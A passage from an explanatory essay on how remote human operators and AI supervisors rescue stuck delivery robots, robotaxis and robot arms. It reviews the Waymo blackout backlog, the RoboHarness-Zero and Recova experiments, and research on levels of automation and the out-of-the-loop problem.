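
Even so, the operator's workload may be light. If one operator covers the whole fleet for its 14 hours a day, 56 kilometres of assisted travel a month works out at about 130 metres an hour, which a robot at walking pace covers in under two minutes.

How much the operator knows when a call comes has clearly changed. At launch, one person had to keep watching two or three robots on a screen, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. By April 2026 the number was more than ten, and it is now more than 20. Woowa attributes the increase to a new monitoring system that gives operators a task only when a robot needs help. At first the operator had probably seen the robot get into difficulty, but now the call is likely to concern a robot the operator has not looked at for some time.

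Sharing one operator among many robots eases Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. A person responsible for 20 robots still regularly has to rescue one, even if each robot rarely fails. This practice may preserve the operator's skill, although the operator loses track of individual robots.

Woowa's results do not suggest that rescues have become slow. The time from dispatch to the customer's pickup fell by 17 percent even though trips grew longer, which would be hard to achieve if operators often took a long time to work out what was wrong. However, an average can hide a few very long stops, and the robots have also become faster: a new, lighter model may travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour, compared with 10 for the old one.

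Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, announced an improved navigation system in December 2026. Rojas reports that the company replaced hand-written rules with a single model that learned to steer from camera and laser data. In the early rollout, interventions by supervisors fell by a third, and robots moved more than 50 percent faster in difficult, crowded places. Serve Robotics describes its remote operators as trained staff who step in when needed for safety.

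A fall of a third is hard to interpret without a starting rate, and in July 2026 BTW Media noted that Serve had not disclosed a rate of remote assistance for its deliveries. It also matters whether the fall is per kilometre or per hour. If it is per kilometre and applies in crowded places, where a robot now covers one and a half times the distance in an hour, each moving robot would still call for help as often per hour as before (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), and an operator could not handle any more of them.

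Waymo has more vehicles per agent than Woowa. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 include an American team that deals with collisions and emergency crews. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, if spread evenly over the week, come to about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. That is too many for one person to watch, and Waymo doesn't ask its agents to do so.

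### When many cars call at once

Staffing ratios like these rely on calls arriving at different times. Suppose an operator has 20 robots, and each calls once an hour and needs one minute of attention. The operator is busy for a third of the hour and answers most calls quickly. If all 20 robots call at the same moment, the last one waits 19 minutes, even though the total number of calls that hour is the same.

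Something similar happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting in already jammed streets.

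The delay built up over several hours. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout. By evening they were meeting so many dark junctions that their requests overloaded the remote staff. Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026) reported that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. One car may account for several of these stoppages. Video at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind robotaxis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had earlier told the state regulator that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

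According to the SFCTA, the surge also delayed answers on the usual backup, the telephone line that Waymo keeps for police and firefighters, so people beside a stranded car had trouble reaching anyone who could deal with it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut had also knocked out mobile phone networks, and some cars may have lost contact altogether. In its own account, Waymo mentions only the backlog.

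There were too few agents for the number of questions, which came from a cautious rule that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. None of this shows that individual agents misunderstood what they saw. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair, although the rule was part of the software.

The remote agents also lacked a view of the whole city. They handled one car at a junction at a time, but thousands of dark signals had one cause, and someone with that view would have needed to decide only once how cars should treat them. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam can mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. During the blackout,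 Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. Its later remedy was to send the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars would cross dark junctions more readily.

The blackout weakens a different part of the companies' case than the Austin bus does. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach its remote staff in time will typically pull over to the side of the road. Waiting for an answer is safe only if the car waits somewhere harmless, and in San Francisco many cars waited in the roadway.

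### Cars that do not call

Remote assistance starts when the software recognises that it needs help. In November 2026 California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, several around closed lanes and roadworks. In one, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused too on first encountering a rolling roadblock, but having the common sense to slow down and stay behind the police car.

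Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide on 18 November and recalled its robotaxis two days later. The recall is a software update that covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Hogan describes no involvement by a remote assistant, so these events are evidence of what the software could not do, but not of whether an operator had lost awareness. The same is true of a delivery robot in Los Angeles that repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling it remotely and that a safety system meant to give way to pedestrians had put the robot in the man's path.

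Remote staff can still be useful after such a mistake. When a Waymo hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, the car braked and stopped in its lane. The student had minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Those tasks required no knowledge of the minutes before the crash, and the agent seems to have managed them well.

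A person watching the freeway pictures might well have recognised the roadblock and prevented the mistake by telling the car to hold back. But a car that misreads a situation with full confidence sends no question to remote staff, and with one agent for every 43 cars, nobody is likely to be watching it without one.

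## AI systems that rescue robots without people

No company could afford to have a person watch every robot for mistakes, but software can watch all of them all the time. If an AI system could also repair the failures it notices, the argument that robots will keep needing human rescue would fail. Researchers tested two such systems in the autumn of 2026.

### One AI model supervising another

*Body and Soul* describes RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which a general AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, supervises a separate robot control policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the tests used Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which can move competently and still do the wrong thing. The researchers audited its failures and estimated that 43 percent involved a wrong decision. For example, when asked to turn on the rear-left burner of a stove, the robot turned the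 front-left knob.

The AI supervisor receives pictures from three cameras, the positions of the robot's base, hand and grippers, and the commands that the robot has carried out since the last check. It can also measure the distance to a point in a picture. The simulator does not reveal where the objects are, so the supervisor has to rely on the robot's sensors, as a remote operator would. It makes its own plan of the task, but normally uses the plan only to judge progress. The policy gets the original instruction and stays in control. Supervision then works like this:

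1. The policy works alone for 160 control steps, about eight seconds of movement.
2. The supervisor checks for progress on the current part of the task. Progress means that the hand has come at least 2 centimetres closer to its target than before, or that this part is finished. If there is progress, the supervisor does nothing.
3. If there is none, the supervisor can reword the instruction.
4. After two confirmed physical failures on the same part, such as two missed grasps, the supervisor can move the robot itself for a limited number of steps. It can do so earlier if the robot drops something or picks up the wrong object.
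5. To hand back control, the supervisor places the robot so that the target is visible and within reach. It keeps hold of anything the robot is carrying, gives the policy an instruction for the current part, and soon checks again.

In one scene, the robot had to get a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board, but it stalled at the drawer. The supervisor told it to fetch the green-handled peeler. The policy delivered a knife instead, so the supervisor guided the gripper to the peeler and let the policy finish.

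### Thirty-seven rescues and eleven losses

The researchers ran each of 200 simulated kitchen scenes with and without a supervisor, starting both runs from the same state. As a baseline, they also ran the policy without a supervisor but repeated the original instruction every 160 steps. They tried GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, as an alternative supervisor.

| | Solved, of the 115 the policy solved alone | Solved, of the 85 it failed alone | Total of 200 |
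|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 115 | 0 | 115 (57.5%) |
| Instruction repeated, no supervisor | 96 | 17 | 113 (56.5%) |
| Supervised by GPT-6.1 Sol | 103 | 23 | 126 (63.0%) |
| Supervised by GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 37 | 141 (70.5%) |

Astra rescued 37 of the 85 failures, but the robot also failed in 11 scenes that it had solved alone. A baseline that only repeated the instruction "rescued" 17 scenes and lost 19, which shows how much results can change from one run to the next. The baseline also succeeded in 15 of the 37 scenes that Astra rescued, so the evidence that Astra made the difference is strongest for the other 22. Astra may not have caused the 11 losses, because the baseline failed in all of those scenes too.

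Astra, the general model added to help with wrong decisions, showed no sign of an advantage with them. It rescued 11 of 29 decision failures (38 percent) and 24 of 50 execution failures (48 percent), in which the robot had the right goal but fumbled the movement. It also rescued two of the remaining six failures, which had no clear cause. These numbers are too small to show that Astra is better at execution failures.

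The policy's existing abilities seem to matter more. Astra rescued 22 of 40 execution failures on tasks that the policy had completed in other trials, but only 2 of 10 on tasks it had never been seen to complete. With four weaker policies, Astra rescued 18 of 141 failures, compared with 6 of 20 with Xiaomi's policy on the same scenes. The researchers had developed the system with Xiaomi's policy, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an AI supervisor apparently helps much more when a robot needs another try than when it lacks the skill.

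Supervision also becomes riskier as the robot improves. Let *b* be the share of tasks that the robot solves alone, *r* the share of those successes that survive supervision, and *s* the share of failures that the supervisor rescues. Supervision does no net harm if the losses are no larger than the gains:

*b*(1 − *r*) ≤ (1 − *b*)*s*

With Xiaomi's policy, the supervisor turned just under 10 percent of the robot's successes into failures. It could have done this to 32 percent of them before the overall success rate fell below the rate without a supervisor. For a robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time, that limit is about 2 percent. A supervisor that rescued and spoiled tasks at the rates in this experiment would lower that robot's success rate to about 88 percent.

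False alarms create a similar problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the effect of alarms that make a simulated robot stop and start again. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than 2 to 3.3 percent of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. One real detector interrupted about 7 percent. The exact limits depend on the assumed penalty for a restart and on how often the robot fails, but a machine supervisor clearly has to leave the robot alone in nearly all the runs that would succeed without intervention.

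### After the intervention

RoboHarness-Zero concludes that supervision breaks down after the supervisor intervenes, not before. Astra, the supervisor, intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both with and without supervision, and in all 11 that it failed only with supervision. In three of those 11, a corrective grasp missed and the control tool then kept the gripper closed, preventing a second attempt. In two more, Astra's first takeover used about half the steps allowed for the task. In another, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. Four of the 11 failures had no clear link to anything Astra did.

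Handing control back to the policy was also difficult. After five handoffs, the policy could not find or select its target, and safety rules blocked six other retries or handoffs. In 20 of the 35 cases where Astra's first intervention came right after a recorded error, the robot later completed that part of the task.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the supervisor may have intervened too late in some of the 46 scenes, out of 48, where it stepped in. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined timing by saving a simulated robot's state throughout 66 failed runs and restarting it from each saved point. They either let the policy continue or had the robot pause, release what it was holding if necessary, back away and try again. In 32 of the runs, neither response had a good chance of success from any saved point, so an earlier alarm would not have helped without a better way to recover.

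Other machine monitors miss some failures entirely. *RESETTLE* (2026) shows seven failed runs in which the monitor never triggered. In one, a bowl caught against a drawer and the policy carried on.

Out-of-the-loop operators are at a disadvantage before they start the repair. Astra did not have this disadvantage, because it had the recent history and checked consistently every eight seconds, yet more than half of the failures remained. Some human rescues would presumably also fail because the repair itself is hard, and better situation awareness would not prevent those failures.

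Handing control back to the policy resembles the human out-of-the-loop problem, although inattention is not the cause. The policy has to continue from a position that the supervisor chose, somewhat as the second mate of the *Crown Princess* had to steer a ship whose settings others had changed. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) tests a remedy for this problem when people do the rescuing. After a person fixes a problem remotely, the system feeds the outcome back to the language model that plans the robot's next actions.

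RoboHarness-Zero has so far worked only in simulation, where time can stop while the supervisor model generates a response. On a real stove, a pan would keep heating during that delay. The system made an average of 71 requests to the model per scene, and waiting for the answers took up 87 percent of the running time.

### Recova and its human teacher

*Recova* works on real robots and keeps a person available. It trains one policy to do the task and another to clear up after failures. A coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs, first builds a simulated copy of the workstation. The agent attempts the task there, studies its failures and develops ways to recover from them. It produced 25 recovery skills for four tasks.

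In one task, a robot stacks rings on a peg in order of size, and a ring can catch on the tip. Every ten seconds, a monitoring model compares recent camera pictures with the starting scene, and it can output a suitable recovery instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down". If the recovery policy has learned that skill, it has 50 seconds to carry it out. The monitor then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. If it is, the robot returns to its home position and the task policy starts again. Restoring the scene first may avoid some of the awkward handoffs in RoboHarness-Zero.

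If the robot has no suitable skill or runs out of time, a light at the workstation turns red and an operator demonstrates the recovery by remote control. If the robot has stalled without disturbing anything, the operator demonstrates the task instead of a recovery. After two interventions in a row, the operator performs the whole next attempt. These demonstrations become training data for the robot.

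In 80 trials across the four tasks, the original task policy succeeded 19 times (24 percent). After training on the collected experience, it succeeded 62 times (78 percent), and adding the recovery skills raised this to 70 (88 percent). The recovery skills cut failures from 18 to 10, but the larger improvement came from the training, which relied partly on human demonstrations. In simulation, Recova averaged 79 and 65 percent on two sets of tests, compared with 72 and 38 percent for the best published competing methods.

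The researchers tracked takeovers by human operators over time on only one task, drawing a mahjong tile, and takeovers fell sharply. An operator took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. But seven episodes are very few, and even if the true takeover rate were still one in three, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no takeovers in seven episodes.

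In a later session, Recova let one person look after four robot workstations for 14 minutes. Human control took up 11 percent of the combined station time, or about six minutes, so the operator was driving a robot for over 40 percent of the session.

### Search missions with and without an operator

An earlier experiment tested how well robot teams perform without an operator directing them. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* covers 16 missions modelled on an underground search competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Four were cave missions that the researchers analysed afterwards. The other 12 formed a controlled comparison, in which three or four robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and mannequins representing survivors. In six of these missions, an expert operator could direct or drive the robots. In the other six,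 the robots chose their own routes, but the operator still had to confirm the objects they reported, and people on foot could stop a robot that was in danger.

The teams with an operator found 90 of 96 objects, and the autonomous teams found 81. The paper's lists for each mission add up to 79 for the autonomous teams, or 81 with two objects reported just after the time limit. Either way, most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on the same course, where the team with an operator found 14 objects and the autonomous team found 7. The autonomous robots had trouble with a narrow gap and missed much of the area beyond it. One operator said of a robot there that "it just needed an operator to teleop it past the chair". In the other five pairs, the teams with an operator found 76 objects and the autonomous teams found 72 within the time limit.

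The operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission on average. They freed robots from nearby obstacles, took them through doors and tight spaces, and sent them to places the software had neglected. They could not rescue a robot that fell over, because it could not get up again. In a separate cave run, however, operators who distrusted the autonomy took control and made robots roll over, which damaged the hardware. There were two emergency stops in the missions with an operator and three in the others, too few to compare.

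These results show what a highly involved expert can add. Each of the two operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs, and they gave the robots directions for 70 percent of the mission time. Someone called in from other work might have taken longer to find the gap or understand why the robot had stopped there. Robot software has also improved since 2022, and a supervisor like Astra might now get a robot past the chair.

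### Fewer rescues or harder ones

One reading of this evidence is that people are gradually becoming less involved in failure recovery. Astra rescued 14 more failures than Sol under the same rules, so better general models may improve rescues without any change to the robot. Recova turns human help into skills the robot can reuse. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a robot recovered in 28 of 80 trials before training on 600 human recovery demonstrations and in 60 of 80 afterward. Delivery companies also report fewer interventions.

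On the other reading, Bainbridge's, people are left with the rare, hard failures. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 2,000 simulated failures into four levels, from those where the robot only has to repeat a movement to those where it has to clear an obstruction it has created elsewhere in the scene. One widely used policy, OpenVLA-OFT, recovered from between 39 and 57 percent of the easiest failures, depending on the set of tasks, but from only 0 to 9 percent of the hardest. The harder failures were also rarer, as this reading predicts.

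Liu and colleagues tested policies without an AI supervisor, and a supervisor might have improved their performance. But they also found that robots tend to repeat a failed movement and make matters worse. A robot that tries to recover before calling for help can therefore make an easy rescue hard. Human demonstrations also bring diminishing returns. In *EgoRecovery*, the first 100 added 14 successful recoveries and the last 100 added two.

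A failure that is hard for a robot to fix may be easy for a person. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes a rare software fault that made a help-desk robot freeze in mid-conversation while its arms kept moving, until someone came and reset it. The reset was quick, and the person needed to be nearby more than they needed situation awareness.

The evidence that robots will call for help less often is fairly good, and there is some evidence that the remaining failures will be harder for robots. There is much less evidence that they will be harder for people. Total human work could also fall even if each call becomes harder. If calls fell by nine tenths but each took three times as long, total human work would fall by 70 percent, but the operator would face a harder problem with less practice.

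Deciding whether people are dropping out of rescues or being left with the hard cases would require a record of every human rescue as a robot improves over months or years. Rescues should become rarer in either case, but the average rescue should take longer and fail more often only if people are left with the hard cases. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts rescues in a suitable way. A robot repeats its task, typically for an hour, and the researchers log each time it cannot go on without outside help. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) also measures how long the help lasts. Most interventions in its forest missions required less than 20 seconds of manual driving.

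Such a record would still not show whether a rescue was slow because the failure was hard to fix or because the operator had lost track of the robot. Researchers could separate the two causes in simulation. They could save the moment of failure, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did, and give the same failure to an AI supervisor, a person who had been watching the robot and a person who had been doing something else. The difference between the two people's results would measure the out-of-the-loop problem, and the AI supervisor's results would show how often a person was needed.

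## Keeping the operator partly in control

The oldest design response to the out-of-the-loop problem is to automate less than the technology allows. The designer leaves some of the work to the operator, hoping this will keep the operator familiar with what the robot is doing. Endsley and Kiris favoured such intermediate levels of automation after their 1995 experiment on route planning.

Keeping the operator partly in control needs no new technology, but it requires a person to be present for work that a computer could have done. Researchers still disagree about how much this helps operators and which part of the work operators should keep.

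### A robot arm among plutonium containers

In an experiment published in 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley tried this approach with a simulated robot arm. Ten students used the arm to inspect containers of plutonium at five levels of automation. These ranged from manual control, where the student planned each movement and drove the arm, to full automation, where the computer did both and the student only watched.

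In between, the student and the computer shared the work. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 scale includes several ways of doing this. In batch processing, the person plans and the computer moves the arm. In decision support, the computer suggests plans too, and the person picks one or substitutes another. In supervisory control, the person only watches but can step in.

Each trial included two failures. A message box announced each one, and the student then had to get the inspection going again.

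While the automation worked, students at high levels of automation finished faster and reported a lower workload. Collisions were more common at the highest and lowest levels than in the middle. Steering every movement gives a person many chances to hit something, and someone who has only been watching may be clumsy when taking over, but the collision counts alone can't confirm either explanation.

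After a failure, students who had been working under full automation recovered most slowly (F = 3.11, p < .05). If the level of automation had no effect, differences this large between conditions would occur less than one time in twenty.

The level of automation affected only level 3 of situation awareness, predicting what will happen next, whereas in the 1995 experiment the loss was at level 2, understanding. In both experiments, though, people kept up with the facts and were worse at drawing conclusions from them.

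With only ten students, two or three unusual ones could have shifted the averages. Every student also began with manual control, so some of the extra speed at higher levels may have come from practice. A lack of practice is less likely to explain the slow recovery after full automation, because the students had already driven the arm by hand.

Message boxes announced the failures, so the experiment did not test whether students would notice them. An operator who has to notice a failure unaided would presumably take longer to recover. But many robots do announce their failures, as with the alert on the hospital technician's phone. For such robots the experiment is fairly realistic, and it suggests that an alert alone doesn't make up for having been out of the loop.

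### Eighteen experiments combined

Other experiments on levels of automation gave conflicting results, and most were small. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues therefore combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They expected more automation to improve performance while it works but worsen people's performance when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

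The researchers needed a common way to rank automation so they could combine experiments on tasks as different as flying and process control. They used the degree of automation, which is greater if the machine does more within a stage of the work, covers a later stage or covers more stages. For example, a pipe-inspection robot that marks possible cracks would rank below one that also recommends a repair, which would rank below one that also carries out the repair. Manual work always ranked zero. The rules can't be used to rank a robot that does all of an early stage against one that does a little of a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments included such a comparison.

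The researchers then measured how closely this ranking matched the results of each experiment, using Kendall's tau. To calculate it, one counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

Suppose an experiment tests four versions of a robot, from least to most automated, and their performance ranks are 1, 2, 4 and 3, where 4 is best. Of the six pairs of versions, five are in the same order in both rankings and one, the last two versions, is reversed. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about .67. A value of 1 means performance always rises with automation, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means there is no overall tendency.

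The meta-analysis gave conditions the same performance rank unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. If only the most automated of three versions performed significantly better, the automation and performance ranks would agree for two pairs of versions, and the third pair would be tied on performance. With the usual correction for ties, tau would be 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82. An experiment can therefore score close to 1 because a single version did better. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a delay of one second can count as much as a delay of one minute.

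Averaging the tau values across experiments gave these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Overall tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four results are in the expected direction. The evidence for better routine performance is strong, but the evidence for the other effects is much weaker than readers may expect from a meta-analysis. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so give smaller p values. With two-sided tests, only the result for routine performance would have had a p value below .05.

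Awareness fell with more automation in five of the experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The robot arm experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley was one of the clearer examples of the trade-off. More automation went with better routine performance (tau = .316) but worse manual performance after a failure (tau = −.408).

The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the original case for intermediate automation. It found no sign of a safe middle level up to which designers could automate and get the benefits without added risk. Each increase in the degree of automation seemed to bring some extra risk when people had to take over again.

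### The boundary between analysis and choice

The extra risk seemed to grow most when automation went beyond gathering or analysing information and also chose or carried out actions. Six of the 18 experiments compared these two kinds of automation. Their overall tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual performance after a failure. On these figures, a person who still has to choose what to do is much better prepared for a failure than one who doesn't.

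The researchers' explanation starts from the generation effect, the finding that people remember something better if they produced it themselves. When a pipe-inspection robot reports that a crack has grown by two millimetres, the engineer must still work out how urgent it is and which repair would fit, and so already has an idea of what the pipe needs if the software later fails. If the robot instead recommends "replace section 12", the engineer can approve the repair without thinking about any of this, which is the same passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed in 1995.

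The explanation is plausible, but little evidence supports the figure of −.90. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. The team also found the boundary in an analysis done after seeing the main results. It is therefore better treated as a promising hypothesis than as an established rule.

The boundary is still a more useful design recommendation than "automate moderately". It implies that a robot can collect and interpret information automatically without reducing the operator's readiness much, but that if recovery matters, the operator should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

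### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Most of the participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task for the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the results were therefore weak evidence about professionals doing complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and in one of those the participants were military personnel working outside their own speciality.

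The four experiments offer little support for the trade-off. More automation made routine performance worse for the military personnel. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any of six measures. Airline pilots did better with more automation, but only the experiment with the controllers tested manual performance after a failure. Before 2018, the meta-analysis therefore contained only one test on professionals of the most important prediction, and that test found no effect.

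Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that levels of automation help designers at all. They cited a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which several airlines that had started with rigidly defined levels gave them up, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

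Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the trade-off themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, while a computerised procedure system did varying amounts of the work for them. The crews' situation awareness rose as the degree of automation increased, contrary to the prediction. Their workload did not fall, and they did not handle failures any worse.

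Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that a valve in the plant had failed to close, while the procedure system kept working. That system was software that helped crews run tests on the plant's pressure relief system, and it would be no surprise if better software helped a crew deal with a faulty valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the software itself would have to stop working or recommend a wrong step.

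They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The criticism is fair, although the meta-analysis had itself included indirect signs of awareness, such as whether people followed wrong advice.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether routine and failure performance traded off. With eight crews per condition, it might also have missed a real difference in how crews handled failures. The operators' own ratings were consistent with the lumberjack effect, because they reported more out-of-the-loop problems as the automation did more.

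In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In some serious accidents, the automation worked as its designers intended but acted on false readings from a sensor.

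Jamieson and Skraaning showed that there was hardly any evidence of the lumberjack effect in professionals doing their own jobs. Their experiment also suggests that automating procedures need not make a crew worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it does not show how a crew would cope if the procedures themselves were wrong. Wickens and colleagues made a good case that this question remained open, but a flaw in an experiment that did not find the effect is not evidence that the effect exists.

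For robots, whether more automation helps the operator depends largely on which kind of failure is more common. When navigation software can't find a way past an obstacle, the automation doing the work has itself failed, and the warning from Wickens and colleagues applies. A burned-out wheel motor is closer to the nuclear experiment if the robot's diagnostic software still works, and more automation may help the operator in that case.

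### Newer tests

The largest recent test, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), again used students, 204 of whom did a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the students had to judge which were in conflict and change an aircraft's altitude where necessary. For the other half, the software identified the conflicts and changed the altitude itself, which put the two versions on opposite sides of the proposed boundary.

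Thirty conflicts occurred over three half-hour sessions. The software dealt with 24 and missed the same six in both groups. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a small to moderate difference compared with the variation between students, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. They trusted the software more and reported a slightly lower workload, though the workload difference could have been due to chance.

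This is better evidence than most of the earlier experiments provide, because each group had 102 people. It supports the prediction that recovery would be slower, but not that it would be less accurate. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the delay may have had another cause.

A 12-second delay makes little difference for a delivery robot stopped beside a wall, but a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 160 metres in that time.

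A related experiment with 192 participants, in which the automation failed only once, fits the boundary less well. Participants whose software only highlighted aircraft were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure than those whose software resolved conflicts. The highlighting group seems to have relied on the highlights to decide where to look.

Some participants had both automatic resolution and highlighting. When only the automatic resolution failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than participants who had automatic resolution alone. When both failed together, they were 15 percentage points more likely than that group to miss the failure. So automation that only directs attention can also leave people badly prepared, particularly if it has never failed before. A display that highlights obstacles for a robot's operator could have the same effect when the software overlooks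 one.

The single failure may explain why the difference was so much larger than in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, whose students faced six failures. People often miss automation's first failure and then get better at catching later ones. For the operator of a very reliable robot, nearly every failure may be a first failure or something close to it.

Jamieson and Skraaning had asked for tests on professionals in complex work, and experiments with students don't meet that request. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) describes another gap in the evidence. Generative AI automates all four stages of a task at once for people with no training in supervising it, and nobody yet knows whether the lumberjack effect is stronger, weaker or different under those conditions.

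### Robot arms, robot teams and convoys

The strongest evidence from robotics for this approach comes from a study of a simulated space arm. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants, acting as payload specialists, move the arm to a series of targets. One kind of automation helped them choose camera views, and another helped them control the arm's path. The researchers varied which stage of the work each kind supported. In some scenarios, either the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed.

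Automation of later stages improved performance and lowered workload while it was reliable, but severely impaired performance when it failed. Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage of automation seemed preferable.

The experiment is only partly independent of the meta-analysis, which had already included its results for routine performance, workload and awareness. Wickens and Li also worked on both. The failure results are new, and they come from a task close to real robot work. Although every level has drawbacks, a designer can still prefer a medium stage if its moderate gains and losses are more acceptable than a large gain with an occasional disaster.

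Experiments on robot teams fit the pattern less well. *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, a 2011 review by Lewis and Sycara, describes a series of tests by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh in which operators directed several robots searching an area for targets. When software planned the robots' paths, operators found more targets and marked their positions more accurately. Marking a target's position requires a good grasp of the surroundings, so this result suggests that automation improved some aspects of the operators' awareness. However, their response times suggested that they were slightly less aware of where the robots were and which way they were facing.

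Automating the collection of pictures made operators less accurate at the main task, marking targets. Under the boundary hypothesis, this should have been safer to automate than path planning, because gathering information comes before any choice of action. Planning a path involves choosing actions, yet automating it helped. Lewis and Sycara suggest that operators may have changed their strategies, in which case the results would not directly measure awareness.

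Another explanation is that the operators' real job was to find targets, and planning the robots' paths took attention away from it. But collecting the pictures may have helped them see how the views fitted together. If so, a designer should consider what the operator learns from a task as well as which stage it belongs to.

Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, tested path planning with larger teams. Pairs of operators controlled 24 robots, either taking 12 each or sharing all 24. The operators set the robots' waypoints by hand or let software plan the paths. Automatic planning again improved performance, but there were also signs, as before, that it might weaken the operators' awareness.

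This split matters for rescue because an operator may know a lot about the building being searched but very little about a robot that has stopped halfway through a door. Even if the search is going well, the operator may not be able to help that robot quickly.

RoboLeader, a software agent from the US Army Research Laboratory, helps one person manage several robots. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested it with 30 people in a simulated convoy made up of the participant's own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. Participants had to keep the right distances between the vehicles and change the route when they met a blocked road or received a warning. Meanwhile, they watched camera images for armed people and vehicles.

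Everyone completed one mission at each of three levels:

- With no help from RoboLeader, the participant managed both the distances and the route.
- At the semi-autonomous level, RoboLeader kept the distances and the participant changed the route.
- At the level that the researchers call fully autonomous, RoboLeader also suggested new routes, which the participant could accept, reject or change.

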